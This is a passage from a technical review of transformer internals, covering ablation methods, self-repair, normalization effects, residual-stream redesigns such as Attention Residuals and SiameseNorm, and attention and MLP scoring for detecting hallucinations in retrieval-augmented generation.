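Zeroing can also add a misleading signal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) measures where a replacement value falls relative to a neuron's normal values. For example, if a neuron's activation is 5 for a true statement and 3 for a false one, the neutral value is 4. Zero is on the same side of neutral as 3 but four times as far away, so zeroing the neuron acts like an exaggerated "false".

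The choice of what replaces the removed outputs matters most when experimenters keep a few components and remove everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that 33% of predictions survived such removal when zeros replaced the other outputs, compared with 5% for averages and 3% for resampled outputs. When the experiment instead removed only the components identified as necessary, the three methods gave results within seven percentage points of each other.

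### How far back later layers read

To find out when later layers stop depending on old contributions, one can give layer n a truncated residual stream that contains only the outputs of recent layers:

h_(n−k):n = Σ (a_i + m_i), for i from n − k to n

The effective layer horizon is the smallest k for which giving layers this truncated stream instead of the full one doesn't noticeably change the model's output.

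An experiment on GPT-2 XL imposed different horizons and measured the model's loss. With the shortest horizons, the loss was nearly 9. It fell smoothly toward the normal value of 3.14 as the horizon grew, and fell fastest for horizons between 10 and 25 layers. GPT-2 small seemed to have too few layers to show a horizon.

GPT-2 XL's residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer, so a contribution of fixed length keeps 64% of its original share after 10 layers and 33% after 25. Hiding contributions from roughly 10 to 25 layers earlier raised the loss considerably, so they apparently still matter after losing a third to two thirds of their share.

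But the curve probably exaggerates how quickly their importance declines. A horizon of 25 doesn't restrict the first 25 layers, because they have no outputs old enough to hide. Some of the improvement between 10 and 25 therefore comes from restricting fewer layers. A fairer test would compare horizons of up to 20 while restricting only layer 20 and later. The truncated stream also leaves out the token's embedding, and it hides attention and MLP outputs together. So the experiment shows that old information matters in GPT-2 XL, but not how much of that information is context.

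### Stopping attention partway through

In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) skipped every attention layer from a chosen depth onward in models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. On questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?", three 32-layer models did about as well as usual if attention stopped after roughly 20–25 layers. The models needed attention in more layers when they had to find the answer in a paragraph. Llama-2-7B could do without it after 27 layers, but Mistral-7B and Yi-6B did not fully reach their normal accuracy at any cutoff. On sums of single-digit numbers, the math model Llemma-7B fell to chance level at every cutoff.

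They also tested whether late attention needs the content of earlier tokens' vectors by shuffling the entries of those vectors at one layer, which preserves each vector's length but destroys its content. Shuffling did no harm in about the last 30% of layers on the capitals questions, but only in the last 10% on the sums. They also froze the earlier tokens' vectors at one layer, so that later layers could attend only to the frozen version. Llemma still worked when they did this from about halfway through its layers. Its late layers apparently still needed information about the numbers from earlier tokens, but that information needed no further processing.

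In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) studied individual tokens in Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, numbered from 0. They zeroed the attention output from a chosen layer onward at every position except the last. They report detailed results for the prompt "While neural networks excel at pattern recognition, symbolic methods". They recorded the gap between the two largest logits for the next-token predictions at "recognition" and "symbolic", along with the entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more tokens.

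At "recognition", stopping attention from layer 1 onward raised the entropy from 2.07 to 9.84, equivalent to going from a choice among 8 equally likely tokens to one among about 19,000. Stopping it from layer 10 onward changed the entropy by 0.97, and from layer 23 onward by 0.20. At "symbolic", the entropy changed by 0.44 when attention was stopped from layer 2 onward, 2.39 from layer 10 and 0.11 from layer 23.

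Nishikawa and colleagues conclude that stopping attention from a later layer generally changes predictions less, and that tokens stabilize at different depths. Their results support the second conclusion more clearly than the first. At "symbolic", stopping attention from layer 2 changed the entropy much less than stopping it from layer 10, even though it removes all the same attention outputs and more. Entropy can also return to its normal value while the probability moves to different tokens. They did not compare the full probability distributions, so a small change in entropy doesn't establish that the prediction stayed the same.

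### Removing attention layers and MLPs from the same models

*What Matters in Transformers?* (He, Sun et al., 2024) removed whole attention layers or whole MLPs without retraining. It scored each one by 1 minus the cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after its output was added, then removed those with the lowest scores. The removed layers of both types were mostly deep, though not the last ones, so the study compares attention layers and MLPs at roughly the same depth. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

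| Model | Intact | 8 attention layers removed | 8 MLPs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 70.3% | 69.8% | 53.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 68.2% | 68.1% | 61.9% |
| Llama-2-70B | 73.9% | 73.7% | 72.5% |

The gap widened as more layers were removed. Llama-2-70B scored 73.8% without 32 of its 80 attention layers and 55.7% without 32 of its MLPs. One of the benchmarks, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, so the answer is usually in the context. On BoolQ, Llama-2-13B scored 80.7% intact, 80.5% without eight attention layers and 63.4% without eight MLPs. A model can therefore do without some late attention layers even when it has to use a text, and it can need its MLPs to use that text.

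Removing some attention layers can have little effect, but removing more lowers performance sharply. Llama-3-8B averaged 67.6% on four benchmarks with all 32 attention layers, 67.4% without eight of them, 55.4% without 16 and 38.6% without 20.

The damage from removing MLPs also depends heavily on which ones are removed. Removing the four lowest-scoring MLPs lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, only from 62.5% to 61.7%. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which removing four MLPs lowered Mistral's accuracy on the same exam from over 60% to under 30%. The most likely explanation is that the two experiments removed different layers.

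*ShortGPT* (2024) removed the attention layer and the MLP separately from Llama-2-7B's last layer and measured perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Perplexity was 7.60 for the intact model, 7.65 without the attention layer and 12.35 without the MLP. The last layer is unusual because its MLP may effectively be part of the final step that chooses a token.

Nishikawa and colleagues zeroed either all attention outputs or all MLP outputs from a chosen layer onward, and did this for many starting layers. For one prompt, they recorded how far the intact model's top prediction fell in the ranking and how much the entropy changed.

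| Removed from layer | Rank, attention removed | Rank, MLPs removed | Entropy change, attention removed | Entropy change, MLPs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 346 | 29,138 | 4.17 | 2.41 |
| 4 | 8 | 112 | 0.09 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 9 | 2 | 0.39 | 3.70 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 0.39 | 4.53 |
| 23 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.86 |

Removing the MLPs damaged the ranking much more than removing attention only when the removal started in the early layers. When it started at layer 10 or 16, removing attention pushed the original first choice further down the ranking, while removing the MLPs mainly changed how widely the model spread its probability. Which type matters more therefore depends on the measure, even in one small model on one prompt.

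The effect of removing attention or MLP outputs also depends on the task and the token. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that attention layers matter more than MLPs in models that compress a text into a single vector for search, the reverse of the usual pattern. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) zeroed the MLPs in layers 19–21 of Gemma-4 while the model answered questions about images. Zeroing them only for image tokens raised the loss from 0.653 to 0.697, while zeroing them only for text tokens raised it to 1.331.

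### When other components compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer, the output of another often changed in a way that offset the loss. They also found that late MLPs tend to lower the probability of the model's most likely token.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of a model compensates when a single head's output is resampled. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but resampling it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. They found this self-repair for many later heads across several model families. The amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes it exceeded the loss, so the prediction improved.

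A model can compensate for a removed head without a backup component switching on. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons of this kind often accounted for much of the compensation.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that this standing opposition explains self-repair more generally. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then changed the signal in these neurons by controlled amounts and measured 81 later components (mostly single neurons). The effect of 68 of them changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those worked against it. They had selected components that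 write words related to truth or falsehood, so the proportion may differ elsewhere in the model.

If they are right, removing a head measures its net effect, after other components have partly counteracted it. That is a reasonable way to tell whether the head changes the prediction, but it underestimates the strength of the head's own signal.

Components that contribute to the same behavior can also look unimportant when researchers remove them one at a time. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) searched five models for the source of sign errors in mathematics. In every model except the Llama model, removing a single MLP reduced the wrong sign's lead by at most 0.63 logits. Removing the identified MLPs together reduced it by 0.9 to 7.1 logits in three of the five models.

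### When removal rescales everything else

Removing a long vector shortens the residual stream, so RMSNorm divides what remains by a smaller number. Suppose a 4,096-dimensional stream is the sum of an MLP output of length 20 and a perpendicular remainder of length 10. The remainder carries a contextual signal with a component of 2 along some direction r, and the MLP output has no component along r. Before any learned scaling, RMSNorm turns that 2 into about 5.7 when the MLP output is present and 12.8 when it is removed.

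| | With the MLP output | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the stream | √(20² + 10²) ≈ 22.4 | 10 |
| RMS (length divided by √4,096 = 64) | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Reading along r after normalization | 5.7 | 12.8 |

The contextual signal reaches the next layer 2.2 times as strong. A neuron that activates only above 8 would now respond, and the model might switch to the answer in the prompt. The MLP had only increased the residual stream's norm, but the switch could easily be mistaken for evidence that it had been supplying a competing answer.

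The same effect can hide the loss of a useful head. Let S be the final normalization factor before removal, S′ the factor afterward, and D the head's direct effect on a logit. Rushing and Nanda derive

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in D.

If the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0, and the stream becomes about 5% shorter (S/S′ = 1.05), then the logit changes by 0.05 × 10 − 1.05 × 0.5 = −0.025, because rescaling offsets almost all of the lost direct effect.

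Zeroing the output of one head in Pythia-160M always reduced the normalization factor on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Replacing the output with its average reduced the factor on 99% of those tokens, and resampling it did so on 91%. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to rescaling. They replaced a neuron's activation with its value for the opposite kind of statement, which does not necessarily shorten the residual stream vector as deletion does.

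Experimenters can control for this by holding the normalization factors fixed during the removal, as Stolfo and colleagues did for single neurons. Checking which answer ranks first avoids the problem at the final normalization but not in earlier layers.

### How well length predicts the effect

The score that He and colleagues used is closely related to relative contribution. If a layer adds a vector perpendicular to the stream and c times as long, the score is 1 − 1/√(1 + c²), which gives 0.005 for c = 0.1 and 0.042 for c = 0.3. He and colleagues used low scores to find many attention layers that the models could do without. When they ranked attention and MLP layers together, they removed at least 14 attention layers from Mistral-7B before any MLP layer. At high removal rates, this joint ranking worked better than removing attention layers alone.

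*Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the published version of this research, gives three reasons why attention layers are redundant: their outputs are small, attention focuses on few tokens, and the tokens' vectors have become too similar. So output size has some predictive value, at least for finding late attention layers that contribute little to benchmark scores.

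But the score also depends on direction, since a vector that points exactly along the stream scores zero however long it is. In several of the cases above, length also fails to predict how much an output matters. The constant part of an attention output can be vital without carrying any information from the prompt, and the late layers of Llama 3.1 70B mattered more to the current prediction than their small contributions suggested. A short output is a reasonable candidate for removal, but finding out whether the model needs it requires removing it.

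### Too weak or no longer needed

If removing a late attention output doesn't change the answer, the output may have been too weak to affect it, or the model may already have copied the relevant information from the context. Only the first explanation would mean that larger contributions had swamped the context.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz provide evidence of early copying. In the question about Italy's capital, they replaced the vector at "Italy" with the one for "France" from another prompt. When they made the swap before a certain depth, the models answered "Paris". When they made it in roughly the last third of the layers, the models still answered "Rome". The models could get that answer only from the word "Italy" in the prompt, so the information must already have reached the last token, and the later layers no longer needed to attend to the country.

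Kim, Na and colleagues (2025), in *First Attentions Last*, cut the connection between each attention layer in GPT-2 and the MLP directly after it, but left the attention output in the stream for later layers. This made the model considerably worse, but did much less damage than removing attention altogether. They suggest that an MLP can partly do without the latest attention output because the stream already contains earlier ones. Removing the first attention layer did far more harm than removing any later one.

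The question about Italy doesn't contradict anything the models learned, so it can't show what happens when context competes with a stored answer. The Colosseum prompt could test this by comparing versions of the story set in Paris and Madrid, with attention turned off from a late layer onward. If the answer still changes with the city, the context arrived before that layer and later attention is no longer needed.

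If the model answers "Rome" in both versions even with attention running, the next step is to check whether the late attention output differs between them. If it doesn't, those layers aren't carrying information about the city. If it does, and a modest increase in its size makes the answer follow the story, the signal was present but too weak. The increase has to be modest because a large enough change in the right direction could produce almost any answer.

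## Training models whose layers contribute more evenly

Removing an output shows whether a trained model depends on it, but that model learned its weights with an ordinary residual stream. Several research groups have changed how the stream combines layer outputs, then trained models with that change. If the contributions of later layers in ordinary models are too small to be useful, a model that corrects this should make better predictions.

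### Why an equal share requires growing outputs

A pre-norm layer adds its output to a growing sum, so each layer has to produce a longer output than the one before it to contribute the same share, and these increases compound. Suppose each of 48 layers adds a vector that is perpendicular to the stream and 30% as long, which turns the stream by about 17 degrees. Each addition lengthens the stream by 4.4%, about the rate in GPT-2 XL, so the next output also has to be 4.4% longer, and the final output has to be about 7.6 times as long as the first. If all 48 outputs were equally long, the final one would turn the stream by only about 7.5 degrees.

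*Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes two further drawbacks of the plain sum. Attention layers and MLPs have to take the same total as input even if different mixtures of earlier outputs would work better for them, and no layer can recover an individual output once it has been added to the total.

### A weighted sum over earlier outputs

The Kimi Team replace the plain sum with a weighted one, and each layer learns its own weighting. They count every attention layer and every MLP as a separate layer, and layer l receives

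h_l = Σ_i α_i v_i, where α_i = exp(w_l · RMSNorm(v_i)) / Σ_j exp(w_l · RMSNorm(v_j)).

Here v_0 is the token's embedding, the other v_i are the outputs of earlier layers at the same position, and w_l is a vector learned in training. The weights are positive and add up to 1, as in an attention head, but they are assigned to layers at one position instead of to tokens. They vary from token to token because the layer outputs vary. RMSNorm keeps an output from receiving a large weight just because its norm is large.

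Suppose a layer has three sources and has learned w = (0, 1):

| Source | Vector | After RMSNorm | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, 0) | (1.41, 0) | 0 | 0.18 |
| Attention output | (0, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 | 0.75 |
| MLP output | (6, −6) | (1, −1) | −1 | 0.07 |

The plain sum is (8, −5), and the weighted sum is about (0.77, 0.35). If a positive second entry favors "Paris" and a negative one favors "Rome", the weighting changes the answer from the MLP's "Rome" to the attention layer's "Paris". The method doesn't inherently favor attention, since with w = (0, −1) the MLP output would get 69% of the weight. Length still matters because the weights multiply the original vectors. Even with a weight of 0.07, the MLP adds a vector of length 0.57, compared with 0.75 for attention.

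The Kimi Team start training with every w_l at zero, which makes all the weights equal. An equal-weight average points in the same direction as the plain sum, and each layer normalizes its input, which removes the difference in scale. The model therefore starts out computing the same thing as an ordinary pre-norm transformer.

Keeping every earlier output takes a lot of memory and communication in large models. The Kimi Team's block version therefore adds up the outputs within groups of neighboring layers. It then applies the weights to these group totals, the embedding and the unfinished total of the current group. Their largest model has 54 layers in nine groups of six. Each finished group combines three attention outputs and three MLP outputs under a single weight, so later layers can't strengthen the attention outputs without also strengthening the MLP outputs in the same group.

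### Results with Attention Residuals

The largest model is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many smaller MLPs and activates only a few at a time, so it uses only about 3 billion of its 48 billion parameters for each token. The Kimi Team trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, once with ordinary residuals and once with the block version. Output size rose steadily with depth in the ordinary model, but in the block version it rose within each group and then fell back, so it stayed bounded.

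The block version scored higher on 14 of 15 benchmarks and tied on the other. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | Ordinary residuals | Block version |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 36.9% | 44.4% |
| Math (competition problems) | 53.5% | 57.1% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 59.1% | 62.2% |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 69.9% | 71.8% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 73.5% | 74.6% |
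| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 81.7% | 82.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 52.2% | 52.2% |

At five smaller model sizes, both versions of the method had lower loss than ordinary residuals. According to the fitted trend, an ordinary model would need 1.25 times as much computation to match the block version. The Kimi Team chose training settings to suit the ordinary model, which should make the comparison conservative.

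They also tested variants of the design in one of the smaller models, where the full method lowered the loss from 1.766 to 1.737. Using the same learned weights for every token gave 1.749, so more than half of the improvement didn't require adapting to the input. Letting each layer read only the embedding and the eight most recent outputs gave 1.764, so most of the improvement did depend on access to distant outputs. Still, this result shows that a model can learn to do about as well as an ordinary one even if no layer directly reads most of the layers before it, presumably because layers in between pass older information along. GPT-2 XL did badly with a truncated stream, but it hadn't been trained with one.

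### What the learned weights favor

Each layer gave the most weight to the output directly before it, which is an attention output for an MLP and an MLP output for an attention layer. Both kinds of output therefore received large weights from some layers. Attention layers spread their weight more widely than MLPs did, with less on recent outputs and more on the embedding.

The Kimi Team break these weights down by the type of layer that receives the outputs, but don't compare the total weight on attention outputs with the total on MLP outputs. Their results therefore don't show that training favors either kind of output. A comparison would also have to account for the lengths of the outputs, just as an attention weight has to be multiplied by the length of a value output.

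A layer might benefit from taking contextual information from one source and stored knowledge from another, using different dimensions for each. The Kimi Team tested something similar by dividing the vector into 16 slices, each with its own weights. This raised the loss of the block version from 1.746 to 1.752. They conclude that an output that is useful to a layer tends to be useful as a whole. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) develops the same idea without adding parameters to the original method.

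### Controlling how far each layer turns the stream

Figliolia and Millidge keep a single stream but store its direction and its length separately. Each layer reads only the direction. They remove the part of its output that is parallel to the stream and rescale the rest to the length √d. If u is the stream's direction, also scaled to length √d, and v is the rescaled output, the update is

u_new = (u + t·v) / √(1 + t²).

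This turns the stream by the angle whose tangent is t. With t = 0.25, the angle is 14 degrees, regardless of the stream's length. Each layer learns a maximum value for t, and a small gate scales that maximum down by a fraction that depends on the stream's current direction. The stored length grows by a factor of √(1 + t²) at each step, but the model uses it only at the end, to set how confident the prediction is.

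Figliolia and Millidge trained mixture-of-experts models with 900 million parameters on 50 billion tokens. They compared five depths from 18 to 40 layers while keeping the number of parameters about the same. Their design had lower loss than the ordinary version at every depth, and the advantage was largest in the deepest models. It also raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, from 50.8% to 51.7% with 18 layers and from 51.5% to 53.4% with 40. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. In the 18-layer model, the design made the norm of the residual stream about 120 times smaller.

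The design also discards the length of each attention output. In an ordinary model, an attention layer can add almost nothing by attending to a sink, which produces a short output vector. Here, rescaling makes that vector as long as any other before the gate is applied, and the gate can't correct for this because it depends only on the layer's input. Figliolia and Millidge considered that the length might carry information about what attention retrieved, but they saw no harm from removing it. They also report weaker attention sinks, as one would expect if attending to a sink no longer makes the layer's contribution small.

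Giving late layers more influence can make early context fade faster. Each turn by an angle θ multiplies the share of the stream's existing contents by cos θ. After 40 turns of 14 degrees, each caused by an output perpendicular to the stream, an initial contextual vector would keep only about 30% of its original share, unless later layers strengthened it. It would keep 53% in an ordinary stream where the first output causes a 14-degree turn and later outputs have the same length as the first. Attention Residuals can avoid this trade-off because a late layer can increase the weight of an old output.

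### Keeping the plain sum alongside a second stream

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SiameseNorm*, combine normalization before each layer with normalization after each addition, the arrangement of the first transformers. The model keeps two streams, X and Y, which both start as the embedding. In simplified form, each layer computes an output o from both and adds it to both:

o = Layer(X + Norm(Y))

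X_new = Norm(X + o)

Y_new = Y + o

The Y stream is the usual growing sum, which keeps training stable. The X stream is rescaled to a fixed length after every addition, so the outputs of later layers aren't small relative to a growing total. The full design also normalizes the combined input and shrinks the output added to X in later layers.

In models with 1.3 billion parameters, this design had lower perplexity than ordinary pre-norm at all three learning rates tested. At the middle rate, its perplexity was 10.43, compared with 10.84 for pre-norm, and training failed when normalization was applied only after each addition. In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, the design lowered perplexity from 7.92 to 7.76 and raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 61.3% to 63.1%. About three quarters of that increase came from one arithmetic test, where accuracy rose from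 48.6% to 58.2%.

Li and colleagues also tried a simpler way to flatten the growth, normalizing the embedding, which raised the stream's starting norm from about 2 to about 45. The norm then changed less over the early layers, but perplexity got worse by 0.4. A larger starting norm makes the first layers' contributions smaller relative to the stream, so a flatter norm curve doesn't mean that layers contribute more evenly.

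Giving layers better access to earlier outputs can also help, even if the plain sum keeps growing. In *Depth Memory*, González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026) keep the ordinary stream and add a fixed-size matrix that stores a compressed record of earlier outputs. Each layer adds a vector retrieved from this matrix to its input. At 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters, their models had lower perplexity than both ordinary transformers and models with Attention Residuals.

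### A retest at 1 to 3 billion parameters

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 modifications with a single training recipe. Each model had about 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 23 billion tokens. To measure chance variation, they trained the unmodified model three times with different random seeds. Its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks was 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points.

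The model with Attention Residuals scored 42.2%, about 29 standard deviations below the baseline. Its loss was 0.33 nats higher, so the probability it gave the correct next token was about 28% lower on geometric average. At 3 billion parameters, the baseline scored 49.9% and the model with Attention Residuals 43.2%. None of the four changes to residual connections improved on the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters.

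Zhao and colleagues report that they checked their implementation against the original line by line, but it differs in two ways. They start w_l at small random values, although the Kimi Team say it must start at zero. They also divide each score by √d, which at their width of 2,048 makes the scores 45 times smaller for the same w_l. The weights therefore start nearly equal despite the random values, but the model may be slow to learn unequal ones. Since a model with equal weights should do about as well as the baseline, neither difference clearly explains such a poor result.

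Zhao and colleagues also used a different training recipe, with dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, a different optimizer and texts of 1,024 tokens. They suggest that the method may depend on scale and training recipe. Scale alone is an unlikely explanation, because the Kimi Team saw improvements in models that used as few as 194 million parameters per token. The retest does show that the method doesn't always help, because its result was 29 standard deviations below the baseline, which is too large a gap to be random variation between runs.

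A second reimplementation, in *Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026), also failed in larger models. It used the running sum after each layer or group as a source, instead of the separate outputs. Neighboring running sums are very similar, and in deep layers of one model the largest weight fell to about 0.2. The paper's own design uses only the change each group of layers makes, and adds the weighted result to the ordinary stream instead of replacing that stream. The table compares perplexities.

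| Parameters | Ordinary residuals | Running sums, stream replaced | Changes, added to stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 38.7 | 37.4 | 37.1 |
| 533 million | 32.0 | 31.8 | 31.2 |
| 1.04 billion | 29.7 | 31.8 | 29.2 |
| 7.6 billion | 17.4 | 18.6 | 16.0 |

This tests a different design from the Kimi Team's full method, which uses separate outputs. It also used far fewer training tokens, with about 0.3 billion for the three smaller models and 1.3 billion for the largest, compared with at least 38.7 billion for each of the Kimi Team's models. The new design changes both the sources and the way the model adds them, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

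### What the results can show about context

The successful experiments support the idea that how a model combines its layers' outputs limits its performance. They don't show that attention outputs in particular had been too small, because Figliolia and Millidge's design and SiameseNorm treat attention and MLP outputs alike, and the block version of Attention Residuals mostly weights them together. The designs also change training. In the 48-billion-parameter model, for example, the gradients used to update the model's parameters became more even across layers. Lower loss could therefore come from easier training, even if contextual information is no better preserved.

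The benchmark scores don't suggest a shift from stored knowledge toward the prompt either. With Attention Residuals, accuracy rose by 1.9 points on TriviaQA, which mainly tests stored facts, and by 0.7 points on GSM8K, where the prompt contains the necessary numbers. The two tests differ too much in other ways for this to be strong evidence. Figliolia and Millidge included BoolQ, which asks questions about a given passage, but all ten of their models scored between 48% and 59%. Always answering "yes" would score about 62%, so we can't tell much from these scores about how well the models used the passage.

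The Kimi Team extended their large model's context to 32,000 tokens but reported no long-context scores and no tests in which the prompt contradicts stored knowledge. Rizwan and colleagues point out that Attention Residuals addresses how information moves between layers, not which parts of the text the model attends to. If no head attends to "Paris" in the Colosseum story, reweighting the outputs of earlier layers can't recover it.

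*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Alice AI Team, 2026) reports long-context scores for a model that uses Attention Residuals. Yandex trained the 80-billion-parameter model on 17.5 trillion tokens before extending its context. With contexts of 128,000 tokens, it scored 74.1% on FinQA and 64.6% on LongMemEval. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, which also uses about 3 billion parameters per token, scored 73.5% and 55.6%. The models also differ in total size and training data, so we can't attribute the higher scores to Attention Residuals.

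## Experiments that amplify attention or weaken MLPs

Retraining changes a model's weights as well as the sizes of its contributions. Multiplying attention or MLP outputs by a chosen factor while the model runs is a more direct test because the weights stay fixed. If information from the context reaches the residual stream but is too weak to determine the answer, modestly scaling up attention outputs or scaling down MLP outputs should make more answers follow the prompt.

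Most of these experiments use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. Models still sometimes produce hallucinations, which here means statements that the documents contradict or don't support. Some researchers attribute many of these hallucinations to stored knowledge that overrides the documents.

### Two scores for context and stored knowledge

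Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, looked for internal differences between truthful and hallucinated answers in Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. Their data came from RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which human annotators marked the hallucinations. The models were answering questions, summarizing news or turning structured data into text.

They gave each attention head an external context score. For every token of an answer, they took the 10% of document tokens with the largest attention weights in that head and averaged the vectors those tokens have after the last layer. With e for this average and x for the last-layer vector at the current position, the score is

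external context score = cos(e, x).

A high score means that the text the head attended to resembles what the model is writing.

Each MLP got a parametric knowledge score, which compares the logit lens's next-token probabilities before and after the MLP adds its output. With P for the probabilities before, Q for those after and M for the average of the two, the score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

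JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_w P(w) ln(P(w)/M(w)) + ½ Σ_w Q(w) ln(Q(w)/M(w))

This score is 0 if the MLP leaves the probabilities unchanged, and it can be at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69. For example, if "Paris" and "Rome" each have a probability of 0.5 before the MLP, and the MLP raises "Rome" to 0.9, the score is about 0.10. Both scores are averages over all tokens of an answer, and neither includes the norm of an attention or MLP output.

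### How hallucinated answers differed

Of the 1,024 heads, 1,006 had a higher average external context score on truthful answers than on hallucinated ones. The heads with the largest differences tended to be copying heads, whose weights raise the probability of whatever token they attend to. Across heads, this copying tendency correlated with the difference in score at 0.41.

The near agreement of the heads is less informative than it looks, because every head's score uses the same vector x. If x resembles the documents less when the model hallucinates, almost any selection of document tokens will have a lower cosine with it. The score also does not measure what a head adds to the stream, so two heads that attend to the same tokens get the same score even if one has a value output of length 10 and the other of length 0.1.

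MLPs in the later layers had higher parametric knowledge scores on hallucinated answers. The differences were apparently tiny in absolute terms, since Sun and colleagues multiplied them by 10 million to plot them. They concluded that late MLPs add too much stored knowledge to the residual stream when the model hallucinates.

They also checked whether the model had attended to the right text. They divided the documents into passages and found the one that received the most attention while the model wrote a hallucinated statement. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether that passage could support the existence of the conflict. GPT-4o answered yes in 77.5% of cases, so the hallucinating model had usually attended to relevant text and still failed to use it.

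This happens in the Colosseum example, where a head attends to "Paris" and the model answers "Rome". But attention weights don't show whether the information got lost inside the head or in later layers. Sun and colleagues suggest that some heads may suppress tokens that other heads have copied.

### Why the knowledge score doesn't isolate stored knowledge

The parametric knowledge score measures how much an MLP changes the predicted words, whatever the source of the change. If "Paris" and "Rome" start at 0.5 each, an MLP that raises "Rome" to 0.9 from memory and one that raises "Paris" to 0.9 because of the story both score 0.10. Some MLP neurons do respond to context. *SI-FACT* (2025) reports that a method called IRCAN identifies these neurons and strengthens them to make the model follow the prompt more closely.

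The score doesn't measure the size of the MLP's output either, since a large output that points along the stream scores zero and a small one in the right direction can score highly. The logit lens may also decode the stream inaccurately in the middle layers.

One comparison in *ReDeEP* fits poorly with the intended meaning of its knowledge score. Sun and colleagues picked out the questions that the model could already answer correctly without documents. When the model then answered these truthfully with documents, its knowledge scores were lower than on hallucinated answers. A high score therefore doesn't simply reflect having the relevant fact in memory. In the hallucinated cases, the MLPs may have been adding wrong associations, or making larger changes because the model was uncertain.

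Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, object that earlier work had shown only that such scores correlate with hallucinations, not that they reflect the use of context or stored knowledge. They measure the use of context by replacing the relevant documents with random ones and comparing the model's predictions before and after. This resembles replacing "Paris" with "Madrid" in the story.

Yeh and colleagues' measure of stored knowledge is still indirect. It is higher when the logit lens takes more layers to settle on the final word. In all four models they used, it was also higher when the model answered without documents, as a measure of stored knowledge should be. This test is a useful minimum requirement, but a measure of general uncertainty might also pass it.

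### Disrupting heads and amplifying MLPs

Sun and colleagues then changed the components directly. In 32 copying heads, they replaced the attention scores with random numbers before the softmax. In a separate experiment, they multiplied the outputs of five late MLPs by 10. As controls, they made the same changes to other heads in those layers and to MLPs in neighboring layers. Both changes increased the loss on truthful answers significantly more than their controls did.

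The experiment with the heads shows that truthful answers depend on where the heads attend, but not that their outputs are too small. Random scores can do harm by moving attention away from relevant tokens. They also spread attention over the whole prompt, so a head that would normally attend to a sink and add almost nothing instead adds an average of unrelated tokens.

Multiplying an MLP's output by 10 takes the model far outside its normal range. If the output is perpendicular to the stream and 30% as long, it normally makes the stream about 4% longer, but at ten times its size it makes the stream 3.2 times as long. After normalization, everything already in the stream has only a third of its usual strength. This alone could raise the loss on truthful answers, even if the MLP stored nothing relevant. Amplifying neighboring MLPs controls for this only if their outputs are about as long as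 this one's.

### Reweighting attention and MLPs together

The same researchers used their scores in a method called Add Attention Reduce FFN, which corrects the model while it generates text. At each token, the method computes a hallucination score, which rises with the knowledge scores of selected MLPs and falls with the context scores of selected heads. If the hallucination score exceeds a threshold, the method multiplies the outputs of the copying heads by a number above 1 and those of the late MLPs by a number below 1.

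On RAGTruth, the method multiplied the outputs of copying heads by 5 and those of affected MLPs by 0.2, so a copying head's output became 25 times as long relative to an affected MLP's. On a second dataset, Dolly, the factors were 2 and 0.5, a fourfold change. Sun and colleagues tested two Llama 2 models and Llama-3-8B and had GPT-4o compare the new answers with the original ones. They report that the method reduced hallucinations "to a certain extent".

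The evaluation wasn't blind, because the instructions to GPT-4o labeled one answer with the method's name and the other "Baseline". Because the method changes attention and the MLPs at the same time, any improvement could come from stronger copying, weaker MLPs or both. Results with factors this large also provide little evidence about whether a model's ordinary attention outputs are slightly too weak.

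### What successful detection can show

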